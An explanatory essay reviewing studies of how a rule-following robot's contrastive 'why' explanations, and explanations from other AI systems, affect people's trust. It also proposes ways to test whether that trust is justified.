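When the user asks why something happened, the program first checks that it did. If it didn't, the robot corrects the user. For example, when asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. If it did happen, the program looks for a different course of action in which it would not have. If there is none, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible, as it does when asked why it didn't buy everything. If there is one, the program compares the rules that each course of action breaks.

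Suppose the user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything. The program constructs a trajectory in which the robot picks up both the glasses and the watch, pays only for the watch and walks out. Because this involves stealing the glasses, the robot replies that it could have left with everything but would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. The robot's final answer is that leaving with glasses it hasn't bought is worse than leaving without the watch.

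That explains why the robot didn't take both items, but not why it left the watch instead of the glasses. To find out, the user has to ask why it bought the glasses. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, which shows that the two choices were tied.

To translate the rule against theft, the program rewrites "for every object, never" as "there is no object for which, eventually". It makes "leave" the main verb and attaches the other facts with "while" and "which". It then drops "eventually", because English speakers usually omit it. The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

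The English version of the shopping rule is "I must leave the store while holding everything", although the formula rewards the robot for each item it brings. Kasenberg and colleagues chose this wording to keep the sentence simple. But a robot that followed it literally would have no reason to buy the glasses, because it would break the rule with or without them. A user who relied on the sentence could therefore wrongly predict that the robot would return with nothing.

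The answers leave out other useful facts too. A user who hears "impossible" doesn't learn that more money would have solved the problem, and one who hears "worse" doesn't learn how much worse. With these priorities, the robot would leave a hundred items behind rather than steal one. If the two rules had equal priority, the program would weigh them against each other, and a long enough shopping list could lead the robot to steal. The robot could give the same answer about the glasses and the watch in either case.

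### What 89 people thought of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and lost one person's data to a technical fault. Each participant read five transcripts of conversations with the robot, and the three groups saw different kinds of explanation:

- The full system gave the answers described above.
- A literal version gave the same content but translated the formulas word by word.
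- A vague version replied, for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and gave no details.

After each transcript, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it makes decisions, and whether they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way". The table compares the full system with the other two. The last column gives the share of variation in ratings that the kind of explanation accounts for.

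| Rating | Full against literal | Full against vague | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | p < .001 | p < .001 | 25% |
| Understood the decisions | p < .001 | p = .001 | 28% |
| Trust | p = .004 | p = .060 | 12% |

The hypothesis was that the full system would earn more trust than both alternatives. The study confirmed this for only one alternative, though Kasenberg and colleagues write that it confirmed the hypothesis. The comparison with vague explanations narrowly missed the usual threshold of .05, so it is weak evidence of a difference. The researchers also describe the results as support for an earlier finding that explanations increase trust, but the experiment can't show whether any of these explanations was better than none, because every group received some kind of answer.

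The result for literal translations is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The content was supposed to be the same, so that better wording would explain the extra trust, but the literal answer printed in the paper contains a logical error. The user asks why the robot didn't leave with everything, and the robot replies that it could have made "leave with everything" *false*, which it already was because the robot had left the watch behind. Participants who noticed had a good reason to trust this version less.

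More importantly, the study measured only how people felt. It didn't ask them to predict what the robot would do in another shop, so someone could have rated their own understanding highly and still wrongly expected the robot to come back with nothing. The robot also followed its rules correctly in every transcript, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have trusted a faulty robot less.

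Even so, most research on explainable AI has less evidence than this. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 that reported a human study.

### What other robot studies add

A robot that follows rules sometimes has to refuse a request, such as when a nurse calls it into the ward before it has disinfected. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a refusal in a firefighting game with 38 players in *When Robots Say No*. Halfway through the game, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was leading someone out of the building, though the player couldn't see this. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

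| Average trust | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason did little to reduce the initial drop, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end was significant (p = .026). On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, scores fell by almost the same amount without the reason (6.4 points) as with it (5.8 points), although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the drop without the reason was statistically significant.

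A hospital robot that explains why it refuses a request would probably benefit in the same way. But the players could not check the explanation they were given. It happened to be true, but the same explanation might have restored their trust just as well if it had been false.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested what people understood as well as what they felt. They trained simulated robots to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, and then moved, blocked or removed objects so that the robots failed or worked inefficiently. For each problem, a neural network generated a picture of what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action. Seventy people tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a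 1 in 16 chance of being right.

People who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the recording and ordinary snapshots. They also reported more trust (p ≈ .034). More trust in the robot would be odd, because it had gone wrong in all four scenarios. But the questionnaire included the statement "I am wary of the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error reports instead. Trusting the reports would have been reasonable, since they had helped participants find the fault.

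The shopping robot could use a similar technique when the user asks why it didn't buy everything. The program could look for a change in the starting conditions that would have made this possible. The robot could then answer "I would have needed more money," which is more useful than "It was impossible."

Adding information can also backfire. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A full explanation lists all the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action, while a contrastive one lists only those that explain why the agent chose it over an alternative. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation contains six items, while the contrastive explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card contains only two: the agent had its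 own card and preferred to use it.

Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings. The table gives median trust on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17* | 3.0 or 3.17* |

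\* The paper gives these two values in opposite orders in different passages.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems (p = .009 and p = .042), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation. Winikoff suggests that the full explanations were too long or complex.

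These results make it more serious that the shopping experiment had no group without explanations, because readers can't assume that an explanation is better than none. They also suggest that it matters which alternative an explanation addresses. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot hadn't flipped the pancake by throwing it, and people preferred the full explanation. Winikoff thinks they may never have expected the robot to throw the pancake, and recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. Similarly, someone who asks the shopping robot why it didn't bring everything may have a cheaper shop in mind rather than theft.

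### Trust can rise without better performance

Higher trust is useful only if it leads people to make better decisions, and the 2023 review that Hurley and colleagues cite found that it may not. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports experiments in which 1,511 people worked on a prediction task with an AI system. Making the system interpretable did not reliably increase trust. Feedback about outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect on trust, but interpretability and feedback both had only modest effects on task performance.

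*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a study of an assistant that teaches chess, concludes that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. It warns about "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but don't improve understanding. The vague answers in the shopping experiment were close to placebic, and they were the ones the full system did not clearly beat on trust.

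Letting people ask follow-up questions may increase the risk. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people reported substantially more trust when they could interact with explanations of what would have happened otherwise. The paper suggests that people tolerate errors more readily when a process seems transparent and lets them take part. The shopping robot offers this kind of conversation, which in a hospital could lead a nurse to excuse a breach she ought to report.

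Explanations don't always have this effect. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes experiments in which people hunted for mushrooms with the help of an AI system. Visual explanations of the system's predictions led to more appropriate trust and better decisions, possibly because people could compare the explanation with the mushroom in front of them. The evidence as a whole is still mixed. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes findings on how explanations affect decisions as inconsistent.

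### Are rules good grounds for trust?

The best argument for rules is that people can test them against what the robot does. If the robot reports that it never leaves a shop with goods it hasn't paid for, one receipt can prove it wrong. An assurance that the robot "acts responsibly" is much harder to test. When the robot breaks a rule, a program can also identify which rule it broke, when, and which object was involved, so the hospital knows where to start looking for the cause.

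Rules can also give the actual basis for a decision. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the usual methods for explaining black-box models do not reveal a model's reasons. The shopping robot has an advantage because it chose its actions by minimising the same violation costs that its explanations compare. A neural policy trained to satisfy the rules would lack this advantage, since it may have chosen its actions in some other way.

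"Why" questions can expose missing rules. Suppose the hospital robot beeps while passing sleeping patients and a nurse asks why. It would reply that it could have avoided beeping without breaking more important rules. She would learn that none of its rules discourages the noise, and somebody could then add one.

But she can only ask about behaviour she has noticed. If a payment fails and the robot still records the glasses as bought, all its answers will repeat that error. The rule may also be faulty. In Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment, people tended to approve faulty rules, and an explanation showing that the robot obeyed such a rule would give them another reason to approve the rule.

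The method of Kasenberg and colleagues also assumes that the robot knows how its environment works, that actions have predictable results, and that the robot has found the best policy for its rules. The program therefore does not allow for the possibility that the alternative was better. A learned policy may well choose the worse action, and its explanations would need a way to report that. In the toy hospital, they would also have to distinguish a wrong turn from a roll down the sloping floor. Kasenberg and colleagues leave explanations of chance results to future research.

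The most basic objection is that a robot's rules don't show how often it succeeds. When a nurse asks what rules it follows, the robot with the worn wheel, which enters the ward clean only 80% of the time, will give the same answer as one that does so 98% of the time. After a successful delivery, both will also give the same reasons for what they did, so she can't tell from their answers which one to watch.

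Rule-based explanations justify only a limited kind of trust. They can give a nurse good reason to believe that the robot is pursuing the right goal, provided somebody has checked the rule against its purpose and the labels against independent records. Trusting the robot to be reliable requires a record of its successes and failures, and the rule helps by defining what counts as a failure.

### What a test of calibrated trust would measure

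*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, divides measures of trust into questionnaires and observations of how often people agree with a system's decisions. Agreement alone doesn't show that trust is justified, because a persuasive explanation can make people agree with a wrong decision. A study of justified trust has to include both reliable and unreliable robots and measure whether people trust the reliable ones more.

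Suppose nurses decide before each delivery whether to let a robot through the ward door unwatched. The table shows how often they do so after different explanations. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Robot that is clean 98% of the time | Robot that is clean 80% of the time | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| Explanation A | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 5 points |
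| Explanation B | 85% | 25% | 55% | 60 points |

Explanation A makes the nurses less able to tell the robots apart, while B helps them watch the robot that needs watching. But in a study that measured only average trust, A would look better and B would appear to have no effect.

The test also needs a standard for when watching the robot is worthwhile. If watching takes one minute and always prevents a breach, and a breach takes 20 minutes to deal with, then watching saves time on average whenever the chance of a breach is above 5%. By this standard, the nurses should watch the worn robot and let the other one through. A hospital would set the threshold much lower if a breach could seriously harm a patient.

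A second measure would be how well people can predict the robot's behaviour. After reading an explanation, they would say what the robot will do in a new situation, and the researchers would compare their answers with what it does. In some situations, a natural reading of the explanation should give the wrong answer. For example, participants could predict what the shopping robot will do when the user wants three items but the robot can afford only two.

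Researchers could also plant faults, such as a missing rule or a wrong label, and count how many faults people catch and how often they raise false alarms. They could also make a robot less reliable partway through the test and record how soon people start to watch it. If its success rate drops from 98% to 80%, the chance of at least one breach in the next ten deliveries is 89%. A nurse who sees the record of those deliveries would probably have reason to be more careful, even if the robot's explanation of its rules stayed the same.
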